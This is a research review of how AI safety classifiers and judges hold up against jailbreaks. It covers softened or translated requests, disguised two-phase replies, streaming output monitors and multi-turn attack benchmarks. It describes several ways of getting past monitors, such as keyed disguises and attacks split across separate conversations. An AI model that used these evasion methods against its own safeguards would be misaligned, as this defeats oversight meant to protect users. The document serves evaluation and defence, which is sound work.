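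The most effective addition was a single sentence. With it, GPT-6 Astra as judge passed 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, and Jev passed 9%. Li and colleagues caution that passing the altered message is not necessarily a mistake, because the sentence also changes what the message asks for. Karne addressed this problem by grading the model's answers. Li and colleagues measured only the judge's verdict, so it is unclear how much harmful content the passed requests would have produced.

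Jev's 9% is only 7 of 79 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The difference from Astra is still too large to be chance. But Jev also flagged 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the language models. These rates can't be compared with the much lower 1% in Karne's study, because Karne measured false positives on everyday conversations, whereas Li and colleagues chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

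The ranking of the judges also changed with the task. Before any attack, Jev detected 62% of phishing emails, while three of the language models detected 77% to 81%. Forged additions that had never worked on harmful requests made Jev miss 19% to 29% of the emails it had flagged. Adding one statement to the emails made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had flagged. The same statement made the other small classifier more likely to flag text when it checked for planted instructions. A classifier's robustness on one kind of content is therefore weak evidence of its robustness on another.

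Most of these attacks were fixed in advance, as were Karne's rewordings, but a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else. Li and colleagues simulated this with an automated search that kept revising its attempts. The search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against Astra, a difference they note could be due to chance. A low success rate on a fixed list of inputs may therefore mean only that the list lacked inputs that work against that particular judge.

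### Other languages

In the best-known early result on languages, Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that GPT-4 refused harmful requests far less often when they were written in languages rare in its training data. Li and colleagues still list changing the language or encoding as one way to get past a model's safety training.

Since then, developers have built guard models for several languages. One of them, PolyGuard, had the highest average F1 score among the systems that Zaratiana and colleagues compared on five sets of prompts. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. PolyGuard scored 89.4, compared with 88.0 for WildGuard and 82.5 for Llama Guard 4. So a guard can cover more languages and still do well on the standard tests. But these averages do not compare the same request across languages, so they cannot show how much of the old gap remains.

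Karne's design would suit that question. A researcher could translate each request, keep its intent fixed, and count how often the model answers and the guard flags nothing in each language. Using the softening results as a substitute would be risky. Translation into a rare language may weaken a guard because it was trained on little text in that language, while softening affects guards in a language they handle well. Retraining on softer wordings would not obviously help with a language the guard handles poorly.

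### Rules for transforming text that the user supplies

A model may also agree to a translation request because its developer wants it to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, tells them to comply with limited requests to transform user-supplied text, even if the result would otherwise be off limits. In the version of 27 October 2025, the permitted tasks include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. The Spec treats translating and summarising alike, whereas Yu Fu and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models would summarise malicious documents but often refused to translate them.

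OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy, especially when ordinary software could make one. If Ana's brother, who knows about the trip, pastes in his own note about Lisbon and asks for a Portuguese version, he learns nothing new from the translation. People who moderate or label harmful material also need help transforming text.

Under this permission, the output may contain only material from the user's own input, so the model may not add forbidden content, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. It also may not correct or clarify instructions meant to cause harm. The user must supply the text itself, not just a title or web address. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises a further exception in an earlier version, under which the models must not transform sexual content involving minors even if the user provides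 it.

These limits exclude most two-phase formats. When Ana asks for the destination as a riddle, the assistant must come up with the destination itself, so the task is creation even if she calls it translation. A model could confuse the two because her message uses the vocabulary of a permitted task. This is a plausible reason why a model might fail to refuse, but OpenAI's rule is not evidence of how often that happens.

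An output classifier cannot apply the rule, because a Portuguese sentence about Lisbon looks the same whether the assistant translated the brother's note or revealed the secret itself. An exchange classifier can check whether the message already contained the content.

Even that check can fail if the two phases take place in separate conversations. Suppose the assistant has been persuaded to write a note about the trip in Portuguese, which Ana cannot read. The next day she pastes the note into a new conversation and asks for it in English. The request falls under the permission because she supplied the text, but she still learns something because she couldn't read the original. OpenAI's reasoning works best when a user can already read the material or could easily have other software translate it, as Ana could here, and is weaker for a private code that only the model can interpret. OpenAI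 also reserves the right to take extra system-level precautions against misuse.

The exact wording of the rule on transformations may have changed slightly since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Spec on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, and both entries mention small edits but not this rule. The rule also describes a goal. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says the Spec is partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

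### How good a disguised answer is

If a disguise gets past the safeguards but ruins the answer, the breach matters less. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether disguises ruin answers on Claude Opus 4, using two that had worked against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Both split the question across several pieces of text and had the model obfuscate its reply. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The model had to reason through each problem before choosing an answer.

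Without a disguise it answered 74.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so someone who guesses blindly would get 25%. Under the simple assumption that the model either works out the answer or guesses at random, the share it works out is

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

| Condition | Accuracy | Estimated share worked out |
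|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% | 66% |
| Milder loss | 49% | 32% |
| Greater loss | 32.3% | 10% |

By this estimate, the model lost about half of its useful answers under one disguise and about 85% under the other. If the model received each question once, the margin of error on the lowest score is about 6.5 percentage points, so the score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

One disguise reduced accuracy much less than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues draw the worrying conclusion that attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on only two examples. A disguise that preserves more quality might also be easier for a classifier to read, but the test measured only accuracy, so it cannot show whether this is true.

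It also leaves out the kind of disguise that is hardest for an output classifier, which relies on a key in the user's message that a reader of the reply would lack. Neither of the two disguises used such a key. Ana's list of shops does, and it would probably add little difficulty for the model, since writing "corner bakery" is no harder than writing "Lisbon". But a long technical answer, unlike a one-word secret, would need many substitutions, and the model would have to keep them consistent while it worked on the problem. The GPQA scores do not measure how quickly errors would accumulate in that case.

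The results also don't separate accuracy lost in reading a scattered question from accuracy lost in writing a disguised reply. Many two-phase formats ask a clear question and disguise only the reply, so if most of the loss came from reading, these formats would lose less accuracy than the GPQA scores suggest.

Restoring the plain text cannot correct the model's earlier errors. If the assistant writes a riddle for Lisbon that fits Porto better, someone who solves it faithfully will answer Porto. A model could avoid some of these errors by working out the answer in plain language before disguising it, but then its output or reasoning would contain the plain version, which a monitor with access could read.

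Other researchers have found similar losses. Souly and colleagues, who created one of the three collections of requests that Karne used, reported in 2024 that jailbreaks which overcome a model's refusals tend to make it less capable. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) made models refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, and then tested whether jailbroken replies were still correct. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Their jailbreaks had to overcome a refusal, which is closer to the situation of an actual attacker. Claude Opus 4 had no reason to refuse GPQA questions, so the Anthropic result isolates the effect of the disguise on performance.

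It is unclear whether stronger models lose less accuracy when content is disguised. A more capable model might handle the disguise and the problem together, and GPT-4 learned to do encryption without tools, which suggests that the disguise itself becomes easier. But an attacker may also need a more elaborate disguise to get past the better classifiers that protect a stronger model. Testing a single 2025 model, Claude Opus 4, under two disguises cannot separate these effects. Separating them would require testing the same disguises on a series of models and reporting the undisguised accuracy of each.

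All of these quality tests replace forbidden questions with harmless ones, because researchers can score a mathematics problem without producing anything dangerous. An automatic grader that labels a forbidden answer "harmful" has not established that the answer is correct, so Karne's 297 harmful answers may include some that would not work in practice. Multiple-choice tests do measure correctness, but only one choice at a time, whereas a person carrying out a long procedure needs nearly every step to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disguise lowers the reliability of each step from 95% to 85%. A procedure of ten independent steps would then be entirely correct 20% of the time instead of 60%. An expert who can spot the faulty steps would lose much less than a beginner, and none of these tests measures that difference.

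## Offline tests of classifiers that read a reply as it is written

Most chat services show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a safety check has to run during the writing too. Suppose Ana's assistant writes 120 harmless tokens about where to get breakfast before an early flight, then describes the old town of Lisbon, which the check is meant to catch. A check on the opening alone would miss the description, and a check on the finished reply would run after Ana had read it. The service could hold back the whole reply until the check is done, but then every user would have to wait.

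Developers disagree about how often a streaming classifier should run. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels every token as safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as the main model produces it. Mishra and colleagues score the unfinished reply at only a few checkpoints. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence while the main model writes the next one, and showing the user only sentences that have passed. If the classifier caught the sentence about Lisbon, Ana would never see it, but the text on her screen would appear about a sentence after the model wrote it.

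Researchers have mostly tested these classifiers offline, on fixed collections of prompts and replies, where no attacker adapts to the classifier.

### Stopping after k flagged tokens

A developer could rerun a classifier trained on complete replies each time a reply grows. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, found that this can cause many more false alarms. Their largest model of this type wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it judged them complete, but about 37% when it judged them token by token.

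Li, Sheng and colleagues trained their own classifier, the streaming content monitor, on labels for individual words. A language model marked the harmful sentences in each reply, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. In use, the monitor classifies each new token, and the system stops the reply once the monitor has flagged *k* tokens, whether or not they are adjacent. As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The researchers suggest a small *k* for children's services and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people.

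Ana's reply can illustrate the trade-off. Let it have 200 tokens, of which the last 80 are about Lisbon. The classifier flags each harmless token by mistake with probability 0.005 and each Lisbon token with probability 0.5, independently of the others. (All of these numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one mistake in the first 120 tokens is

1 − 0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.45.

| *k* | Chance of stopping during the 120 harmless tokens | Chance of stopping a fully harmless reply of 200 tokens | Lisbon tokens written before the stop, on average, if the opening gets through |
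|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.4% | about 9 |

No service could accept a *k* of 1 with this classifier. A *k* of 5 nearly eliminates the false alarms but releases about seven more tokens. How much those tokens matter depends on the secret. A city's name takes only a token or two, so Ana would probably learn it under either rule, whereas nine tokens of a long technical procedure are worth little. The table also makes the larger *k* look better than it would be in practice, because real mistakes come in clusters. A harmless sentence about preventing overdoses could cause five false flags in a row.

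The 45% also matters for test results. Ana's reply is harmful as a whole, so a test that only records whether the classifier stopped it would count an accidental stop during the breakfast advice as a success. The streaming content monitor needed only the first 18% of a reply's tokens on average, which Li, Sheng and colleagues present as a strength. But the harmful words in their data were spread fairly evenly through the replies, so many replies probably turned harmful early. The 18% is therefore weak evidence about replies with a long innocent opening.

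### Two conversations with the same opening

Labels on individual words are hard to get right. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found substantial label noise in a manual inspection of the streaming content monitor's data. Most safety datasets have only one label per conversation, which causes a problem that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Suppose two conversations contain the same breakfast advice, but one continues with Lisbon and has the label "harmful", while the other continues with opening hours and has the label "harmless". Let *q* be the probability of harm that the classifier gives at some token in the shared opening. With the standard training loss (cross-entropy), the two conversations together contribute

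−log q − log(1 − q),

which is smallest at *q* = 0.5. The classifier therefore learns to treat harmless breakfast advice as a coin toss.

One response is to treat the classifier's score on an unfinished reply as a forecast. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) train a classifier to predict whether a reply will become harmful, using sampled continuations of the unfinished text. If half of the continuations are harmful, the correct score is 0.5. Their 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 81.9 on replies, compared with 80.4 for the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size. Forecasts help most when the text so far shows where the reply is heading, so they help less when that text is breakfast advice.

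Training a classifier with labels at many positions in each reply can also greatly improve how well it judges unfinished replies. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained one classifier with labels only at the end of each prompt and reply, and another with labels at 128 more positions in each reply. Both had an F1 score of about 81.5 on complete replies. On replies still in progress, with thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, the first caught 19.9% of the harmful replies and the second 83.5%. A good score on finished text is therefore very weak evidence that a classifier will work on unfinished text.

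### Anthropic's probe and its loss function

Cunningham and colleagues keep the single label per conversation and change how much each position counts in training. Their classifier is a linear probe. At each token *t* it takes the main model's internal activations ψₜ, by default from all layers, and computes a score

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b,

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. A positive score means that the probe considers harm more likely than not.

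Training replaces each score with the average of the last 16, so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 4, the average is about −2.6. Averaging also causes some delay. If the tokens score −3 until the reply turns to Lisbon and 4 from then on, the average becomes positive only at the seventh Lisbon token. The deployed version uses a running average that takes less computation, so its delay would be somewhat different.

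The loss for a conversation is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses ℓₜ at each position:

L = Σ wₜ ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ).

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Anthropic used τ = 1. The numbers for a conversation with three positions are as follows.

| Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the conversation is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
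|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.2% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

If the conversation is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.03, compared with 1.73 under equal weights. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it detects the harm later. If the conversation is harmless, the same scores give a weighted loss of about 4.0, compared with 1.4 under equal weights, so training strongly discourages confident false alarms. This suits a streaming check, where a single flag blocks the rest of the reply.

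Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which human testers tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. More attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the averaging or the weighting, or gave the probe fewer layers. The probe did better than a classifier built on a very small language model and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

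The probe also takes little computation. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe of all layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Combining monitors helped little in Karne's tests but more in Anthropic's. The scores of Anthropic's probe and the Haiku classifier were less closely correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the mixing weights that worked best on the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well. Anthropic has since made the probe the first stage of a larger safeguard system.

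The 1.4% figure does not measure how early attacks were flagged, because even a very late flag counted as stopping the attack. The exchanges were also limited to 20,000 tokens, and Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs generalise poorly from short inputs to long ones. New designs solved this problem, but broad reliability also required more varied training data.

Ant Group has reproduced the benefit of the weighted loss. Its researchers trained several probes on the same model and data, changing only the training method. They measured the area under the curve for tokens, which is the probability that a random harmful token gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Across three datasets, the average was 0.923 with equal weights and 0.948 with Anthropic's weighted loss. The *SingProbe Technical Report* argues that an untrained probe's scores are mostly noise, so weighting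 by them could amplify early mistakes. This concern is reasonable, but the report's own method, which starts with nearly equal weights and lets them diverge as the scores become more distinct, also averaged 0.948.

### Harmless openings in a benchmark

The same team built SingStreamBench because most harmful replies in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. Some of its replies give background information or a disclaimer before the harmful part. In other examples, the user asks several questions and the assistant answers the harmless ones first.

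On the streaming content monitor's dataset, the strict version of the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard scored 0.955, and Ant Group's copy of Anthropic's probe scored 0.956. On the larger version of SingStreamBench, with 2,428 samples, they scored 0.845 and 0.934. Two classifiers that score almost the same on ordinary replies can therefore differ a lot on a benchmark that includes long harmless openings. The openings may not explain the whole gap, since the benchmark also varies the prompts and includes safe refusals. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the same language model annotated both the benchmark and Ant Group's training data, which may also have given the probe an advantage.

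### Stopping before the harm appears

A classifier can also stop a harmful reply too soon. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies and compared these positions with where three classifiers stopped. The streaming content monitor and the streaming Qwen3Guard stopped near the beginning much more often than unsafe text appeared there, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreaction to single keywords. In Ana's case, such a classifier would end the reply at the word "flight" in the breakfast advice. This would keep Lisbon secret, but it would also interrupt travellers who have no secret to extract.

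The third classifier, the paper's own, needs no labels on individual tokens. It monitors 32 internal features of an existing guard model that tend to be active in unsafe conversations, and its stops matched the human marks more closely. Its average F1 on replies was also higher, at 84.3 compared with 77.0 for the best other streaming classifier, but nearly all of this lead came from one of the three datasets. The timing comparison used replies in which the unsafe part was easy to locate, so its results may not hold for subtler cases.

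Zibakhsh and colleagues found fewer premature stops. They replayed 813 unsafe replies with the first unsafe sentence marked, and set the thresholds to flag at most 5% or 1% of a collection of safe replies. At 5%, a smaller streaming Qwen3Guard flagged 84.7% of the unsafe replies. Its first flag was inside the unsafe passage in 77.1% of all the unsafe replies, or 91% of those it flagged. The two studies used different model sizes, thresholds and replies, so premature stopping could depend mainly on settings.

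The study also compares the guard with Ant Group's probe and with the researchers' own design, ToRA, which runs a slightly modified copy of the main model's upper layers alongside the originals.

| Classifier | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 5% and 1%, in tokens | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 and 17 | 86% |
| Ant Group's probe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 and 12 | 1.6% |
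| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 and 8 | 3.5% |

At the stricter setting, all three caught about 23 or 24 percentage points fewer replies and reacted later. On a different set of safe replies, the guard flagged 8.6% and ToRA 8.3%, both above the 5% limit. The main model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so the extra time needed may be different for a large commercial service.

### Predicting the rest of the reply before stopping it

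*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model to reduce false alarms. When the streaming classifier flags a token, the second model predicts a summary of the rest of the reply, reasons about it and produces its own verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". If the breakfast advice set off a false alarm, the second model could predict more breakfast advice and classify it as safe, so the reply would continue.

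With GPT-4o as the protected model, the system blocked 7.2% of sensitive but harmless cases, down from 28.4%. The average attack success rate over four sets of jailbreaks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. Results with DeepSeek-R1 also improved.

The prediction accounts only for the drop in wrongful blocks. Without it, wrongful blocks returned to 28.7%, while attack success stayed at about 12%. This makes sense, because a second verdict that has to agree with the first can cancel a flag but cannot add one. The lower attack success came from a change in the first classifier's training. The researchers mainly measured attack success, wrongful blocks and total running time. None of these shows how much harmful text a user could read while the second model was still reasoning, which matters when the harmful part of a reply is short.

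### Replies whose meaning changes later

None of these tests has separate results for replies in which a later phase changes the meaning of an earlier one. Anthropic's stored attacks may include such replies, since its testers had used disguised replies before, but the 1.4% figure covers all the attacks together. SingStreamBench has the most similar timing, but its harmless openings stay harmless however the reply ends.

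One of the four jailbreak sets that Wang and colleagues used disguises both the question and the reply, but they don't report a phase that restores the plain meaning. With GPT-4o, this set had the highest attack success rate of the four against their system, at 27%. A small guard let through 69% of these attacks when it read only the prompt and 73% when it also read the complete reply, so reading the reply is little help to a classifier that can't decipher the disguise.

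Two-phase replies would also be hard to label. For SingStreamBench, a language model reads each reply one sentence at a time and marks the first sentence that makes the text so far unsafe. If the assistant recommends the corner bakery and later explains that this means Lisbon, a labeller without Ana's list would mark the explanation. A classifier that stopped the reply at that sentence would get full credit for timing, even though Ana would already have learned the answer from the recommendation.

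## Benchmarks of attacks spread over a conversation

In a live conversation, unlike in the offline tests, Ana can read the assistant's refusal to name the destination, ask instead what she should pack, and build on the answer. Researchers call this a multi-turn attack, where a turn is one message and the reply to it. Most benchmarks of such attacks test models without separate classifiers. The model sees the whole conversation, so its failures in these tests cannot come from seeing only part of it.

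### Human testers in 2024

In an influential early test, Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had experienced testers attack four versions of a small Llama 3 model, each trained with a different defence against jailbreaks (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024). The testers used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Up to three people worked on each request, with 30 minutes each and no limit on messages. For comparison, the researchers also ran six automated attacks that send only one message.

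| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | At least one of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's best-known claim is that human attackers achieved success rates above 70% against defences that held automated attacks to single-digit rates. In the table, this is true of LAT and CYGNET but not of the other two defences. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, and Li, Han and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human result.

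They give a similar warning about the whole comparison, because the human and automated attacks worked under different conditions. The people could use several messages and adjust how random the model's replies were, while some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals. The people also had a time limit, while the automated attacks generally had a limit on steps or computing power. About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, but that figure would include conversations where the first message failed and contributed nothing to the second message's success. The testers sorted their successes by tactic, and obfuscation worked against all four defences. So did asking directly, which suggests that persistence may have mattered as much as disguise.

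### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They gave each model the same 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. They then ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversation.

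Many models that refused nearly all single prompts did much worse in conversation. The failure rates of the five Claude models rose from 2–4% to 11–16%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rose the most, from 18.10% to 73.35%.

Amazon's three models changed in the opposite direction. The rate fell from about 64% on single prompts to 29% in conversations for Nova Lite, from 65% to 31% for Nova Micro, and from 34% to 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite, the lowest conversational rate in the study. Nova 2 Lite would have ranked among the weaker models on single prompts alone.

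Cisco tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning mode. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation from 88.30% to 43.47%, and that of single-prompt attacks from 34.15% to 23.98%. These figures support Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, which reported that reasoning cut the success rate roughly in half, and contradict Infosecurity Magazine's report that it made the model much more vulnerable. This is one of the study's cleaner comparisons because Conley and Chang tested both settings in the same way, but it covers only one model.

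Cisco grouped the conversational attacks into five strategy families: role-play, contextual ambiguity, refusal reframing, information decomposition and gradual escalation. The attacks' average success rate across all models ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. The study is only indirect evidence about two-phase output formats because none of the families isolates them.

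### Conversation or just more attempts

A multi-turn attacker gets several chances, which would raise the success rate even if the conversation itself did nothing. If one prompt works with probability *p*, and every try is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For GPT-5.4, with *p* = 0.0274, this gives 13.0% for five tries and 24.3% for ten. Cisco reported 24.7% in conversation. Ten blind tries could therefore account for the whole increase, while five would account for about half. The same calculation for other models, using Cisco's rates, gives these results:

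| Model | Single prompt | Five independent tries (calculated) | Reported in conversation | Independent tries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 21.6% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 13.0% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63.2% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 87.6% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 74.6% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
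| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 99.4% | 28.9% | Less than 1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 87.5% | 7.9% | Less than 1 |

Assuming five tries per attack predicts the conversational success rate to within two percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, which seems to support the retry explanation. But attacks on the Nova models succeeded less often in conversation than with single prompts. Extra tries with the same prompts cannot lower the chance of success, so something else must differ between Cisco's two tests.

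The difference most likely comes from the prompts. Cisco did not use the same requests in both tests, and it deliberately included single prompts with high success rates. Failures on single prompts were also concentrated in a few templates, and the most effective one worked 37.5% of the time across all models. The Nova models may be especially weak against templates that the conversational attacks did not use. If so, their lower rates under conversational attacks would not mean that conversation made them safer. Similarly, part of GPT-5.4's increase could come from conversational attacks on easier topics.

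Cisco's way of counting successes is another problem for the calculation. Conley and Chang count successes per attack, which they describe as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns. But they also report about 4.8 attacks per conversation and don't state how many turns an attack could take. If an attack is a series of messages, the retry formula is a reasonable comparison. If it is closer to one message within a conversation, then 24.7% is a rate per message, and blind retries would leave that rate at 2.7%. The earlier turns would then have to be helping, unless the conversational prompts were better.

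### Why repeated tries are not independent

The formula also assumes that every prompt has the same chance of working. If instead 2.74% of the prompts always worked on GPT-5.4 and the rest never did, the success rate would stay at 2.74% however many times each prompt was tried. Real prompts fall between these two cases, so the formula gives an upper limit for exact repeats.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, provide data that show how far below this limit the real rate can be. They replayed scripted conversations up to ten times and counted a conversation as successful if any replay worked. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with Llama Guard as the judge:

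| Collection of conversations | One try | Five tries | Ten tries | Ten tries if independent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1.9% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 17% |
| Scale AI's successful human jailbreaks | 40.2% | 50.0% | 55.7% | 99% |
| MultiBreak | 74.8% | 85.7% | 88.4% | Over 99.9% |

CoSafe's single-try rate is similar to GPT-5.4's rate in the Cisco study, and ten tries raised it by only 2.5 points. If GPT-5.4 behaved the same way, repeating identical prompts would explain little of its increase. An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal has a better chance, because the new wording may work where the old one never would. But Ana could also reword her question in ten fresh conversations. To measure what conversation adds, a researcher would have to give two attackers the same goals and number of messages, and let only one keep the history.

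Some studies come close to this design. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports similar peak success rates for attackers limited to one turn (73.1%) and attackers allowed three (77.4%). *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in one, and attributes the difference to adaptation. However, five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Ha, Kim and colleagues found in *M2S* (2025) that multi-turn jailbreaks can remain effective when condensed into a single prompt.

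These results suggest that an attacker who already knows what to write often doesn't need the back-and-forth, though it may help them work out what to write. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that about half of a successful conversation's messages were enough on average to regain the same progress, but they note that the attacker may have needed the earlier messages to discover the later ones. A failed conversation can therefore be a useful warning to a defender even if the successful one that follows contains no trace of it, but only a stateful monitor could still use that warning in the next conversation.

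### How MultiBreak selects its attacks

MultiBreak contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, based on 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Song and colleagues trained language models to write attacks, tested the attacks on several target models, and kept those that succeeded often enough. They rewrote attacks that worked on only some of the target models, then trained the attack-writing models again on the successful attacks.

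Success rates will be high on a benchmark whose attacks were selected for success, so MultiBreak's 74.8% on GPT-4.1-mini does not estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The choice of judge also matters, because Llama Guard and a small GPT model helped to select the attacks and later graded them. With Llama Guard as judge, MultiBreak's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini was 34.6 points above that of the next-best collection. The lead was about 10 points with the GPT judge, and with gpt-oss-safeguard, which had no part in the selection, MultiBreak was about a point behind. Much of MultiBreak's apparent advantage on this model may therefore come from attacks that particular judges tend to grade as successful.

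Song and colleagues also compared single prompts with conversations that had the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. Using the same goals improves on Cisco's design, but a different system wrote the single prompts, and the conversations had already been selected for success. The largest reported gain, 44.8 points, comes from the categories where single prompts had done worst. Choosing categories this way exaggerates the gain, since some probably had low single-prompt success rates partly by chance.

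### Equal budgets for attackers

The number of attempts also complicates comparisons between attacks. *TRACE* (2026) describes common test protocols that allow three or six complete conversations per harmful goal, so their success rates include retries. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured this effect by running five published multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests under two budgets. The generous budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The restricted budget allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restart after a failure.

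Under the restricted budget, the success rate of the most successful attack on GPT-5 fell from 81% to 46%. That attack depended heavily on being able to backtrack and try again. Another attack, which made little use of the extra exchanges, stayed at about 24% to 25%.

Zhang and colleagues then counted an attack as successful only if three automatic judges agreed. Under this rule and the restricted budget, the highest success rate on GPT-5 was 25%. Of the five attacks, the one that had ranked last by its original method rose to second, while the one that had ranked second fell to last, with its success rate dropping from 71% to 8%. Published success rates for multi-turn attacks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the judge.

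In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the retry rules the same and compared two ways of varying an attack over up to 15 complete runs. One used a single fixed strategy and relied on random variation in how the attacking model worded its messages. The other used a different prepared strategy for each run. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and both versions ended with about the same success rate.

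Repeated sampling can therefore work about as well as elaborate planning. This only partly supports the retry explanation, because each run was a full conversation in which the attacker reacted to the replies. The experiment shows that starting over helps, but not that ten single messages would have worked as well as one ten-turn conversation. Providers still have a reason to count failed conversations per account, since an attacker can benefit from restarting without any new ideas.

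### Judges and sample sizes

Repeated tries also multiply a judge's false positives. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a judge mistakes 2% of harmless replies for successful attacks. If it checks five replies in a conversation and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

A model that never gave a harmful answer would then score 2% on single prompts and nearly 10% in conversation, similar to Claude Opus 4.5's scores in Cisco's study. There is no evidence that Cisco's judge had this error rate. But Conley and Chang used the success labels already in their data without rechecking them, so they cannot rule out such an effect.

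MultiBreak compares automated judges with human judgments and finds errors in both directions. On a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83% of the benchmark's attacks as successful, while the GPT judge counted 27%. In a sample of that model's replies, the GPT judge never flagged one that people considered harmless, but its verdicts matched theirs only 13% of the time. Its errors were therefore all harmful replies that it missed, so people considered at least 87% of the sample harmful. Llama Guard's total was closer to the truth, although it wrongly flagged 60% of the few harmless replies.

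The GPT judge's verdicts on replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matched people's 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Llama Guard. No single judge was best for every model, so a ranking of models may partly reflect how accurately the judge assesses each model's style of answer.

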